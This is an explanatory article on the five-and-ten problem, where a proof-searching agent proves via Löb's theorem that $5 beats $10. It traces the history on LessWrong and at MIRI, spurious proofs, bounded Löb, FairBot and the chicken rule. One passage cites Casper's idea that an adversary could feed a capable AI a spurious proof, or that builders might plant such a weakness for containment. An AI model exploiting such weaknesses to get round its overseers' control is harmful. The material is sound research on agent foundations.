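# The five-and-ten problem: how an agent that reasons about its own actions can prove that $5 beats $10

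## The choice between $5 and $10, and an agent that proves the wrong answer

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory about agents that reason about themselves. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to write down a general procedure that gets this right when the agent knows its own workings well enough to work out what it will do. Once it knows which bill it will take, asking what would happen if it took the other means asking about an event it knows will not occur, and the usual formal tools handle such questions badly. In the best-known form of the problem, the agent chooses by searching for mathematical proofs. It finds a valid proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, so it takes the $5.

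Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are interested in this problem because the confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. They do not offer it as a forecast of how real machines will fail. Textbook decision theory starts from a function that assigns a payoff to each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest payoff. That suits someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game and presses buttons. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about starts with no such function. Its own action is one more fact about the world, and only one action ever happens.

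### Programs, proofs and Löb's theorem

We can state the puzzle exactly by treating the agent and the world as two computer programs. The agent program A returns 5 or 10, the bill it takes, and the universe program U returns the payoff. We write A() and U() for the values they return. Each program can refer to the other's source code and to its own by quining, the technique that lets a program print its own text. A program needs only instructions for rebuilding its text, not a full copy of it.

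The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers with axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so we can code them as numbers, and PA can prove facts about them. If a program halts and returns 5, PA can prove this by following the run step by step. PA is also sound, meaning it proves only true statements about the whole numbers, so it will never prove that a program returns 5 when it returns 10.

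The "if ... then" of PA is the material conditional, so "X → Y" means only "X is false or Y is true". "If 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100" and "if 7 is even, then 7 is less than 100" are therefore both true, because 7 is not even. Mathematicians accept that both are true, even though neither describes what an even 7 would be like.

Finally, for any statement P, let □P be the arithmetical statement that P has a proof in PA. Since PA is sound, □P → P is true for every P, but PA does not prove every statement of this form. According to Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

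Löb's theorem is easy to misstate. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* includes a puzzle in which someone writes it as a single implication, (□C → C) → C, and then derives by ordinary logic that every statement without a proof is true, including "2 = 1". The mistake is to assume □C → C, when the theorem requires PA to have proved it.

Another example that comes close to the five-and-ten problem is a sentence H that logicians construct so that PA proves it equivalent to □H, or "H has a proof". PA then trivially proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. H has a proof just because a proof of H would make H true.

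### Where the problem came from

An early version of the problem used numbered actions instead of dollars. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, outlined a theory in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its own computation. In a comment beneath the post, Gary Drescher described an agent with numbered actions, each worth its own number. After valuing action 7 at 7, the agent considers what would follow if it chose action 6. It knows that it maximises value and that an option worth 7 is available, so it infers that action 6 must be worth at least 7, which contradicts the fact that action 6 is worth 6. Drescher traced the contradiction to the false premise that the agent chooses action 6, and concluded that somebody has to decide which facts the agent may use when it considers an action it will not take.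 If the agent sets aside the fact that it maximises value, it can correctly value action 6 at 6. Other choices of what to set aside give other decision theories.

Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) that his own theory avoids the mistake by surgery on a causal graph, which sets the decision's output directly and draws no conclusions about what led to it, including the agent's motives. A later MIRI paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, raised a difficulty for ordinary causal surgery. An accurate description of the world contains transistors or neurons, and it is not obvious how to draw a graph in which "the action" is a single node that can be cut.

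The LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* tells the same story with money. The agent reasons that it is a money-optimiser, so if it chooses the $5, the $5 must be the larger sum, and therefore it should choose the $5. The entry also gives a variant that relies on the material conditional. The agent concludes that it will never choose the $5. Since a false statement implies anything, it derives that choosing the $5 yields some enormous payoff, and so it chooses the $5. The entry says that whether a given algorithm makes this mistake depends on what it can deduce about itself. In the variant as told, the agent takes the $5 after proving that it never will, which is impossible if its proof system is sound and so proves only true statements. It was therefore plausible for a time that sloppy informal reasoning caused the trouble and that an agent restricted to valid proofs would avoid it.

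Slepnev (2010) described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, meant as a concrete form of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT is a family of theories, begun by Wei Dai, in which an agent picks the policy that is best given that its algorithm follows it. Slepnev's program looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", and returns the action whose theorem has the largest u. Slepnev tried it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing $1,000. When the problem is written as a program, the prediction is another call to agent(). Short proofs show that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one.

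Slepnev knew that most of these theorems have false premises, but argued that this does no harm. The agent acts on the theorem with the largest payoff, which makes its premise true, so the agent must receive that payoff. The agent also can't use a contradiction to prove that some action would bring it limitless riches, because it would then take that action and fail to get the riches, which would show that arithmetic is inconsistent.

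All of that is correct, but a commenter under Slepnev's post pointed out that it applies only to the winning theorem, not to the losing ones. The commenter illustrated this with an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. The world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent is 99% confident of two statements, "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5". It takes action 2 and gets 5, so both statements are true, the first because its premise is false. The commenter did not think the same thing could happen to an agent that used proofs, unless the world was so complicated that the proofs were too long to find.

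Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing that an agent could prove the wrong answer this way. A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action has some payoff, where the payoff statement is true only because the agent does not take that action. In Slepnev's example, the payoffs are 5 and 10. A separate program gives the agent a proof about which action is best, and the agent checks the proof and acts on it if it is valid. By Löb's theorem, a program that only searches for a proof that the 5 is the best available will find one. The agent correctly verifies that proof and takes the 5.

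The name "5-and-10 problem" appears in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013), a short note from a MIRI workshop. The note links to a comment under Yudkowsky's 2009 post, apparently as the source of the name. Its main contribution is to trace the weakness to the comparison of actions. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action will bring in at least $7. It relies on one theorem, about the action it does take, so the premise is true and the agent does get at least $7. An agent that wants the most it can get must compare actions, so it also relies on theorems about actions it then does not take. Fallenstein adds that a less ambitious agent, which abandons a fallback option only for something provably better, is exposed in the same way.

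### The two programs and the proof

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is of this last kind, with the $10 as its fallback. In outline the two programs are:

```
A():
    for a long but limited time, search for proofs of
        "A()=5 → U()=x  and  A()=10 → U()=y"
        with x and y drawn from 0, 5, 10
    if a proof turns up in which x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                           return 10

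U():
    if A()=10:  return 10
    if A()=5:   return 5
```

The universe pays out whatever bill the agent takes. The agent seems safe at first. It takes the $5 only if it finds a proof in PA that the $5 beats the $10. Since the $5 does not beat the $10 and PA proves nothing false, there should be no such proof, and the agent should fall back on the $10.

But whether the sentence in question is false depends on what the agent does. Let P be the statement "A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=0". If the agent returns 10, the universe pays 10 and the second half of P is false. If the agent returns 5, P is true. So there are two stories to choose between. In one, P has no proof, the agent takes the $10 and P is false; in the other, P has a proof, the agent takes the $5 and P is true. Soundness is compatible with both. Löb's theorem picks out the second:

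1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent, if it searches for long enough, finds one. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
2. The universe program then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P, A()=5 → U()=5, is true.
3. The agent has returned 5, so A()=10 is false. A material conditional with a false first part is true, and therefore the second half of P, A()=10 → U()=0, is true.
4. Both halves hold, so P is true. Steps 1 to 3 have shown that if P has a proof, then P is true: □P → P.
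5. The argument so far uses only the source code of the two programs and elementary logic. PA can carry it out, so PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The supposition in step 1 is therefore correct. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Strictly, □P has to mean "P has a proof within the agent's time limit", so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs. The argument then works if the agent can search for long enough.

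Two other pairs of payoffs have x greater than y, namely 10 with 0 and 10 with 5. PA cannot prove either one. If it did, the agent would act on the proof and return 5, the universe would pay 5, and PA would have proved the falsehood that taking the $5 pays 10. The only pair favoring the $5 that a sound system can prove is therefore the one with the correct payoff for the $5 and an incorrect payoff for the $10.

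### Why a valid proof misleads the agent

PA's proof is valid, and P is true. PA also proves the sentence we would want, A()=10 → U()=10, which follows from the first line of the universe program. The two conditionals about the $10 are consistent with each other. Together they imply that the agent does not return 10, which is true.

The agent goes wrong in how it uses P. Its program treats "A()=10 → U()=0" as information about what it would get if it took the $10, but a material conditional doesn't provide that information. Someone outside the problem can check what would happen by replacing the agent with a program that returns 10 and running the universe again, which then pays 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this test assumes somebody has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder into which another agent can be inserted, and they consider making that division most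 of the work. The agent inside the universe has only a set of facts, some of them about itself.

Swapping logic for probability does not remove the difficulty. The standard recipe judges an action by the probability of each payoff given that action, and for the $10 this is

Pr(U()=10 | A()=10) = Pr(U()=10 and A()=10) / Pr(A()=10).

If a Bayesian agent is certain it will take the $5, it assigns probability 0 to A()=10, so the conditional probability of any payoff given A()=10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code is certain of its action before it deliberates. The proof-searching agent can prove any payoff for the action it does not take, while the Bayesian agent cannot calculate one. Leaving a little doubt about the action makes the conditional probability defined, but does not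 guarantee a sensible value. Demski and Garrabrant call misleading judgements of this sort, whether they come from proofs or probabilities, spurious counterfactuals.

We can usually make sense of a counterfactual even though its premise is false. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" is about a match that nobody struck, and philosophers commonly explain it by considering a possible situation, otherwise much like the real one, in which somebody did. No such situation exists for the agent program. Its output follows from its code just as 7 being odd follows from arithmetic, so if the program outputs 5, "A()=10" contradicts a mathematical fact. An agent that compares its options must therefore reason about something logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant call for "counterlogicals" in place of counterfactuals, and note that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual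 reasoning.

A cleverer or more patient agent would not notice the mistake, because further deduction would not reveal anything the agent has overlooked. A longer search only makes it more likely to find the proof of P, and finding A()=10 → U()=10 as well gives it no reason to reject P, since both are theorems. Experience does not help either. The agent predicts that the $5 will pay 5, takes it and receives 5. It never tests its prediction about the $10, because that prediction leads it to leave the $10 alone.

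People also make odd predictions about actions they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may try to imagine taking the $5 and conclude that she would have to be blind. Her prediction is absurd but harmless because it counts against the worse option, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem makes its absurd prediction about the $10, the better option.

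## Which proof the agent finds: search order, proof length and limited time

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in setting up their example, in which only a proof that ranks the $5 higher can move the agent from its default, the $10. They also consider a symmetrical agent with no default, which looks for any proof of the form "A()=5 → U()=x and A()=10 → U()=y" and takes whichever action the first such proof ranks higher. If it first finds the proof in which the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10, it takes the $10, but if it first finds a proof of P, in which the $10 pays 0, it takes the $5. Its choice therefore depends on its search order. The existence of the spurious proof also depends on that order, because if the agent takes the $10, P is false and has no proof.

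### Could a contrary proof turn up first?

A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects to the argument from Löb's theorem, which supposes that P has a proof and infers that the agent will find it and return 5. An agent that stops at the first relevant proof might already have stopped at one that ranks the $10 higher. To exclude this, the agent would have to prove that no contrary proof comes earlier in its search. The obvious way is to prove that no provable statement has a shorter disproof, but that comes close to proving that its own proof system is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The agent could instead search only for a proof of P and ignore all others. The argument would then work, but only for a peculiar agent that can never take the $10.

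This objection fails against Demski and Garrabrant's original agent. That agent acts only on proofs with x greater than y, so a proof that ranks the $10 higher does not stop its search. If it finds another proof with x greater than y before it reaches P, it still returns 5, which is enough for the argument. Its code also allows it to take the $10, which it does if time runs out before it finds such a proof. The objection does have force against the symmetrical agent, which might stop at a proof that ranks the $10 higher before it reaches P. We therefore cannot tell from the two programs that a proof of P would make P true, and without that step Löb's theorem does not apply.

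The lopsided agent is also less contrived than it looks. It has a fallback action, which makes it what Fallenstein calls a "meliorizer". This is a natural design for an agent with limited time, which usually can't find the best action, let alone prove it is the best.

Fallenstein's "satisficer", which needs only a proof that an action pays at least 7, never takes the $5, because it relies only on a theorem about the action it actually takes. But someone has to choose the goal in advance. Either bill meets a goal of at least 4, and with a goal of at least 12 the agent never finds an action it can take.

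### Valid proofs from a biased source

An agent that is willing to act on a proof about any action can also go wrong if something else selects the proofs it sees. Slepnev gave an example of this in 2012. Vladimir Nesov and Patrick LaVictoire, who posts on LessWrong as orthonormal, had asked for a formal version of Fallenstein's worry about spurious proofs. In the discussion of his own posts, LaVictoire had guessed that an opponent could plant the ingredients of a spurious proof in its own source code, where an agent reading the code would quickly find them. It was hard to see how this could work, because the proof would have to describe what the agent does when it reads that same proof, and no proof can contain its own full text along with other material.

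In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev got round this with a program Q that generates the proof. The proof can then refer to "the output of Q" without spelling it out. In outline, the programs are:

```
U():
    if A(Q())=1:  return 5
    otherwise:    return 10

A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
        "A(Q())=a → U()=u  and  A(Q())≠a → U()≤u":  return a
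    otherwise:  choose in some other way
```

Action 1 earns 5 and anything else earns 10. The agent would happily act on an honest proof that another action earns 10, but Q never gives it one. Q goes through all possible proofs, looking only for a proof of this statement, X:

"A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5."

Suppose X has a proof. Q finds it and passes it to the agent, which checks it and returns 1, so the universe returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X has a proof, X is true. PA can prove this from the source code, so by Löb's theorem X has a proof. Q finds that proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

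The search-order objection does not arise here, because Q accepts only proofs of X. Nesov observed in a comment that this is the only difference between Q and an ordinary search, which would also accept a non-spurious proof. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't trust a source of proofs merely because all its proofs are valid.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) treats the flaw as a weakness that an adversary could use against a very capable AI system. Casper uses "Achilles heel" to mean a weakness that causes predictably bad decisions in unusual situations and little or no harm elsewhere. Casper's agent, which is simpler than Slepnev's, takes an action whenever it has a proof that it will. A proof that it will take the $5 would lead it to take the $5, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent takes the $5 whether an adversary presents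 the proof or the agent finds it unaided. Casper suggests that people might deliberately give a system this weakness to help contain it, but warns that the weakness may not last.

### Why preferring short proofs does not help

Searching short proofs first may not protect an agent from spurious proofs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly lengthen when the universe becomes harder to predict. The strategy seems promising in the original problem because the legitimate proof depends on only two lines of the universe program, while the spurious proof has to account for the agent's whole search.

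Slepnev's example shows how a spurious proof can be shorter than a genuine one. Suppose we add a long calculation to the branch of the universe program that pays 10. A genuine proof that this branch pays more must work through the whole calculation. The spurious proof needs only the branch that pays 5 and the fact that the agent takes it.

Suppose the honest proof takes 1,000 symbols and the spurious one 20,000, so that a search by length would reach the honest proof first. We then add a calculation that takes a million symbols to trace. The honest proof now takes 1,001,000 symbols and the spurious one still takes about 20,000, so the search reaches the spurious proof first, even though every action pays the same as before. Slepnev warned that a designer could run into this by accident. A program that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may start with the action that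 has only a spurious proof in its favor.

Slepnev then changed the problem so that the long branch pays 0 instead of 10. The spurious proof never used that branch, so it still works and the agent takes the 5. This is now the correct choice, so testing the agent in this universe would reveal no problem, even though the agent has no better reason for its choice than it had when the choice was wrong.

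The argument from proof length shows that a spurious proof can be shorter where both kinds are available, but not that every agent has a spurious proof to find. In the comments under *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, LaVictoire asked whether anyone could write a universe that fools an agent which goes through all proofs in order of length and acts on the first relevant one. Slepnev did not know. A commenter called gRR proposed several universes that themselves search for proofs, and Slepnev replied to an early version that the agent "could find a different proof earlier". gRR then noticed that a later version failed because it gave 0 for the supposedly better action no matter which agent it faced, so taking the 5 was not a mistake.

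### How much time is enough

Löb's theorem in its usual form guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length, so an agent with limited time might give up before finding it. Critch (2016, revised 2019) proved a version for proofs of bounded length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Put simply, if PA proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then for every k above some threshold, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

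To apply this to the five-and-ten problem, suppose Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches through all proofs of up to k symbols, and let p(k) be the statement P about that agent. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the agent finds a proof that favors the $5 and takes the $5, which makes p(k) true. This holds for every k, so the agent takes the $5 whenever k is large enough. An agent with a very small k finds no proof and takes the $10, so extra time makes the agent's choice worse.

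Critch's proof keeps track of how many symbols each step needs:

1. Construct a statement ψ(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Here g(k) grows more slowly than k but faster than log k.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof that short. By checking it, PA can also prove that ψ(k) has such a proof. Together these give a proof of p(k), and for large k the total is less than k symbols.
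3. Since □ₖp(k) → p(k), it follows that p(k) is true. So a short proof of ψ(k) would make p(k) true, which is exactly what ψ(k) asserts. PA has therefore proved ψ(k) for all large k.
4. Step 3 is a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. To obtain ψ(k) for one particular k, we only have to write that number into the proof, which takes about log k binary digits. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

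The second step depends on how many symbols PA needs to confirm that a given proof is valid. Critch expected this number to grow in proportion to the proof's length in practical systems, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) assumed that it does. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the assumption with a proof that, for a specific proof system built on PA, the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. This weaker bound is enough because the proofs that need checking can be little longer than log k, and any fixed power of log k eventually falls far below k. They also verified the bounded theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its size.

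### Proofs that bring about cooperation

Critch wanted the bounded theorem for a different problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Critch's version, two players each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player receives nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Critch's players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

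Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to move first. A short enough proof that they cooperate would lead them to cooperate, so the bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists. When Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both searches would reach their limit without finding a proof and both programs would defect.

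Self-fulfilling proofs can also do harm. A program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect looks friendlier than FairBot, but for large k, two copies of it each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. The same reasoning leads two FairBots to cooperate, because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation instead.

FairBot is safe for the same reason as Fallenstein's satisficer. It acts on a statement about what its opponent really does, so if its proof system is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects. Critch and colleagues also describe a program much more like the five-and-ten agent, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Two copies of this program always act alike because they run the same code, so if one cooperated, the other would too. Yet for large k both copies defect. A proof that both defect also yields a proof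 of the conditional, and a proof of the conditional leads both to defect, so Löb's theorem applies again. Each copy acts on a spurious proof about cooperating and receives 1 when it could have received 2.

None of these results depends on the order in which the programs search through possible proofs. Critch and colleagues note that two FairBots could try the proof of the cooperation theorem first and finish in a fraction of a second. Each program looks for a proof of only one statement, so no other proof can end its search early. A symmetrical agent can also stop when it proves other statements, so a spurious proof about it would somehow have to show that its search for contrary proofs fails.

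Duclaux and colleagues show that proving such a failure can require a long proof. They consider a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If a proof of at most k symbols could always show what a program did after a search of this size failed, there would be such a proof that this program defects, and its search would have found it. Some failed searches therefore take more than k symbols to certify. The number of extra symbols needed is related to an open problem about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be. Löb's theorem alone does not settle whether a symmetrical agent that searches by length will take the $5.

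## The chicken rule and the search for the best payoff first

A spurious proof about an action holds only because the agent does not take that action. Vladimir Nesov's remedy was the chicken rule, which says that if the agent proves it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. The name comes from the game in which two drivers steer at each other and the first to swerve loses. An agent with a sound proof system never has to act on the rule, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false, and a sound system proves nothing false.

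Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011. That December, Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, combined it with a provability oracle, an idealised device that says correctly whether a statement has a proof, however long. Slepnev's earlier agent needed a limit on the length of its search, and nothing in the problem told the designer what the limit should be. An agent with an oracle needs no limit. If S is a sound formal system such as PA, the new agent works as follows:

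1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a some payoff u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If there is no such payoff for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev again used Newcomb's problem as the test. Action 1 is to take only the closed box, and action 2 is to take both. Two lemmas show that the agent takes one box.

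**Lemma 1.** S proves both A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000. Both follow from the universe program alone, whatever the code of A is.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved A()=1 → U()=42. The payoff can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove A()≠1. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, or some other action that S had also ruled out. Either way, S would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. The same argument applies to action 2.

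The agent therefore finds the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000 and takes one box. The same argument applies to the five-and-ten problem. S proves that taking the $10 pays 10. If S also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the chicken rule would make the agent take it.

A drawback of the chicken rule is that the agent cannot predict its own action. If S proved A()=10, it would also prove A()≠5, and the agent would take the $5. We can prove from outside S that the agent takes the $10, but only by assuming that S is sound, which S cannot prove.

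### Which payoff to test first

The chicken rule looks like an arbitrary patch, which raises the question of whether an agent needs it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, worked out what happens to an agent that has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in some order, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action yields each one, and records the first payoff that gets a yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the highest-numbered action.

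The theorem rests on three assumptions besides the soundness of PA. The agent has an oracle, so it can use any proof that exists. The universe is "transparent", meaning that PA can prove the true payoff of each action. Finally, the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decides.

Under these assumptions, the agent records either the true payoff of an action or the first payoff on its list. PA always proves the true payoff. If the agent records a different one, PA proves two payoffs for the same action, and so proves that the agent does not take it. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent stops at the first payoff on the list and records it.

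Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that an agent with two actions takes the worse one if that action's true payoff and first-tested payoff are both higher than the better action's first-tested payoff. Otherwise, the agent takes the better action.

Suppose the agent tests 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would record 0 for the $10. It would record 5 for the $5, since 5 is both the first payoff tested and the true one, and so it would take the $5 rather than the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

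Now suppose the agent tests 0 first for both actions, and that the $10 is the higher-numbered action. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $5, the agent would record 0 for the $5 and either 0 or 10 for the $10. It would take the $10 in both cases, because a tie goes to the higher-numbered action. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take the $5. The agent still records a spurious payoff of 0 for the $5, but it takes the $10. If the numbering were reversed, the agent would take the $5.

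A designer who does not know the payoffs in advance can't rely on such luck. Suppose the agent tests some ordinary number first for each action, and let A be the action with the lowest number. If another action really pays more than A's number, the agent will never take A, however much A pays. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the only safe order is to test the highest possible payoff first for every action. If payoffs have no upper limit, the agent tests a symbol for infinity first.

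This amounts to playing chicken. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record an infinite payoff for that action and would then take an action with an infinite recorded payoff. PA would have proved that the action it took pays an infinite amount, which is false. So PA cannot prove that the agent does not take some action, and the agent records only true payoffs.

### Modal UDT

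Slepnev later found a design, called modal UDT, that needs no separate rule. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which Slepnev posted under the name cousin_it, restates the agent in provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. Modal UDT goes through the payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it goes through the actions and takes the first one it can prove leads to that payoff. If it finds no such proof for any payoff, it takes a default action.

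In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an action that PA proves pays 10. PA cannot prove that taking the $5 pays 10, because the agent would act on the proof and receive 5. PA does prove that taking the $10 pays 10, so the agent takes the $10. It never checks whether an action pays 0, the step where the original agent went wrong. The chicken rule is implicit in this search order. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best payoff, and the agent would take it because it looks for the best payoff first.

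The two designs do differ in what the agent can know. If modal UDT considers the $10 before the $5, the answer to its first question is yes, and PA can prove that the agent takes the $10. PA then also proves that taking the $5 pays 10, or any other amount, but the agent has already stopped searching. Fallenstein pointed out that spurious proofs can therefore exist for this agent, though only when it gets the best payoff anyway. *Third-person counterfactuals* identifies a related drawback of dropping the explicit rule: when the agent can prove that it will not take an action, its proofs no longer assign that action a single payoff.

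Provability logic is decidable, meaning a computer can always tell whether a statement in it is a theorem. Modal UDT can therefore run on an ordinary computer without an oracle, if the problem can be written in that logic. Fallenstein also proved that for any problem in which the payoff provably depends only on the action, adding some true axiom to PA lets modal UDT get the best payoff available. The simplest such axiom lists each action's payoff, which makes the result seem trivial, but a strong enough axiom about consistency also works.

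Slepnev came to see modal UDT as a good idea that led no further. In his view, the real world is more like a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all change step by step according to simple rules) than a formula in provability logic, and an agent needs a decision theory that can handle such a world. He also thought that modal UDT worked only for a single agent, because two such agents would be unpredictable to each other and neither could prove enough about its own options to choose.

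In 2023 a LessWrong author reinvented the chicken rule, this time for an agent without an oracle. The agent searches through proofs in order of length until it finds a payoff for each action. If it finds a proof that it won't take an action before it finds that action's payoff, it takes the action. As long as PA is consistent, no PA proof that the agent avoids an action is shorter than the shortest proof of that action's payoff. This blocks the most direct route to a spurious proof, which is to prove first that the agent won't take the action. There might still be other routes, and the author suggested that the agent could keep looking for somewhat longer proofs before it accepts a payoff.

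### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen showed that something like the chicken rule is hard to avoid, but was still not happy with it. An agent that follows the rule seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Benson-Tilsen offers the theorem as some small evidence that an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs may have to have crippled self-knowledge. This is a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic, but it does little to defend the rule.

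The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability 0, which would prevent the Bayesian agent's division by zero. But in a framework that Christiano and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to logical statements, the rule may only raise the action's probability from 0 to an infinitesimal.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different objection, using an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. From scans of its brain, we might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving anything about its choice. We could also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture 10. Together, these would let us prove any payoff we like for choosing 10, and the chicken rule supposedly would not be triggered, because nobody has proved anything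 about the action itself. The post makes the same argument with a perfect predictor in place of the mental picture.

This objection fails against Slepnev's agent. If S proves that the agent pictures only 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, then S also proves that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle reports that this proof exists even if no one has written it down, so the rule applies. The objection is stronger against an agent with limited time, which might find the spurious payoff just before it finds the proof that triggers the rule. The post's broader objection, that the rule removes one contradiction without specifying what a correct counterfactual would be, is harder to answer.

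### What the agent considers when it considers an untaken action

Fallenstein made this complaint precise using models of PA, which are mathematical structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but others contain additional "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A statement is provable in PA exactly when it is true in every model. So when the agent proves that an action pays 10, the payoff is 10 in every model in which it takes that action.

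The chicken rule guarantees that each action has at least one model in which the agent takes it, so the agent's judgements are not vacuous. But the agent judges the actions it does not take in reality entirely by strange models, in which one of the additional "numbers" counts as a proof that the agent will not take the action, and this triggers the rule.

Fallenstein built a version of the five-and-ten problem to show that this matters. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. A program that simply takes action 1 gets 10. Modal UDT takes action 2, because in every model where it takes action 1, it does so only because PA "proves" that it doesn't, so the payoff there is 0. Fallenstein acknowledged that every version of modal UDT also fails on a problem designed to punish whatever that version does, but in such a problem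 the agent could not have done better by acting differently, and here it apparently could. The agent also can't detect the problem from its proofs, since PA proves exactly one payoff for each action.

Sam Eisenstat found a similar example while testing a conjecture by Garrabrant about proof length. The informal idea was that if "X → Y" has a short proof, and "X → not Y" has only much longer proofs or none, then Y is what would really happen if X were true. This would have separated genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones without any special rule. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat used these two programs:

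```
U():
    if A()=1:
        if PA is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:            return 0
    otherwise:  return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10":  return 1
    otherwise:                      return 2
```

PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0:

1. Let T be PA with one extra axiom, "A()=1 and U()≠0". We reason inside T.
2. The agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0, so PA is consistent.
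3. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
4. PA can check that proof and work out that the agent acts on it. So PA also proves A()=1, and therefore U()=10.
5. PA therefore already proves T's extra axiom, and adding it to PA changes nothing. Since PA is consistent, so is T.
6. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so T is inconsistent.
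7. PA therefore refutes the extra axiom, which means that it proves A()=1 → U()=0.

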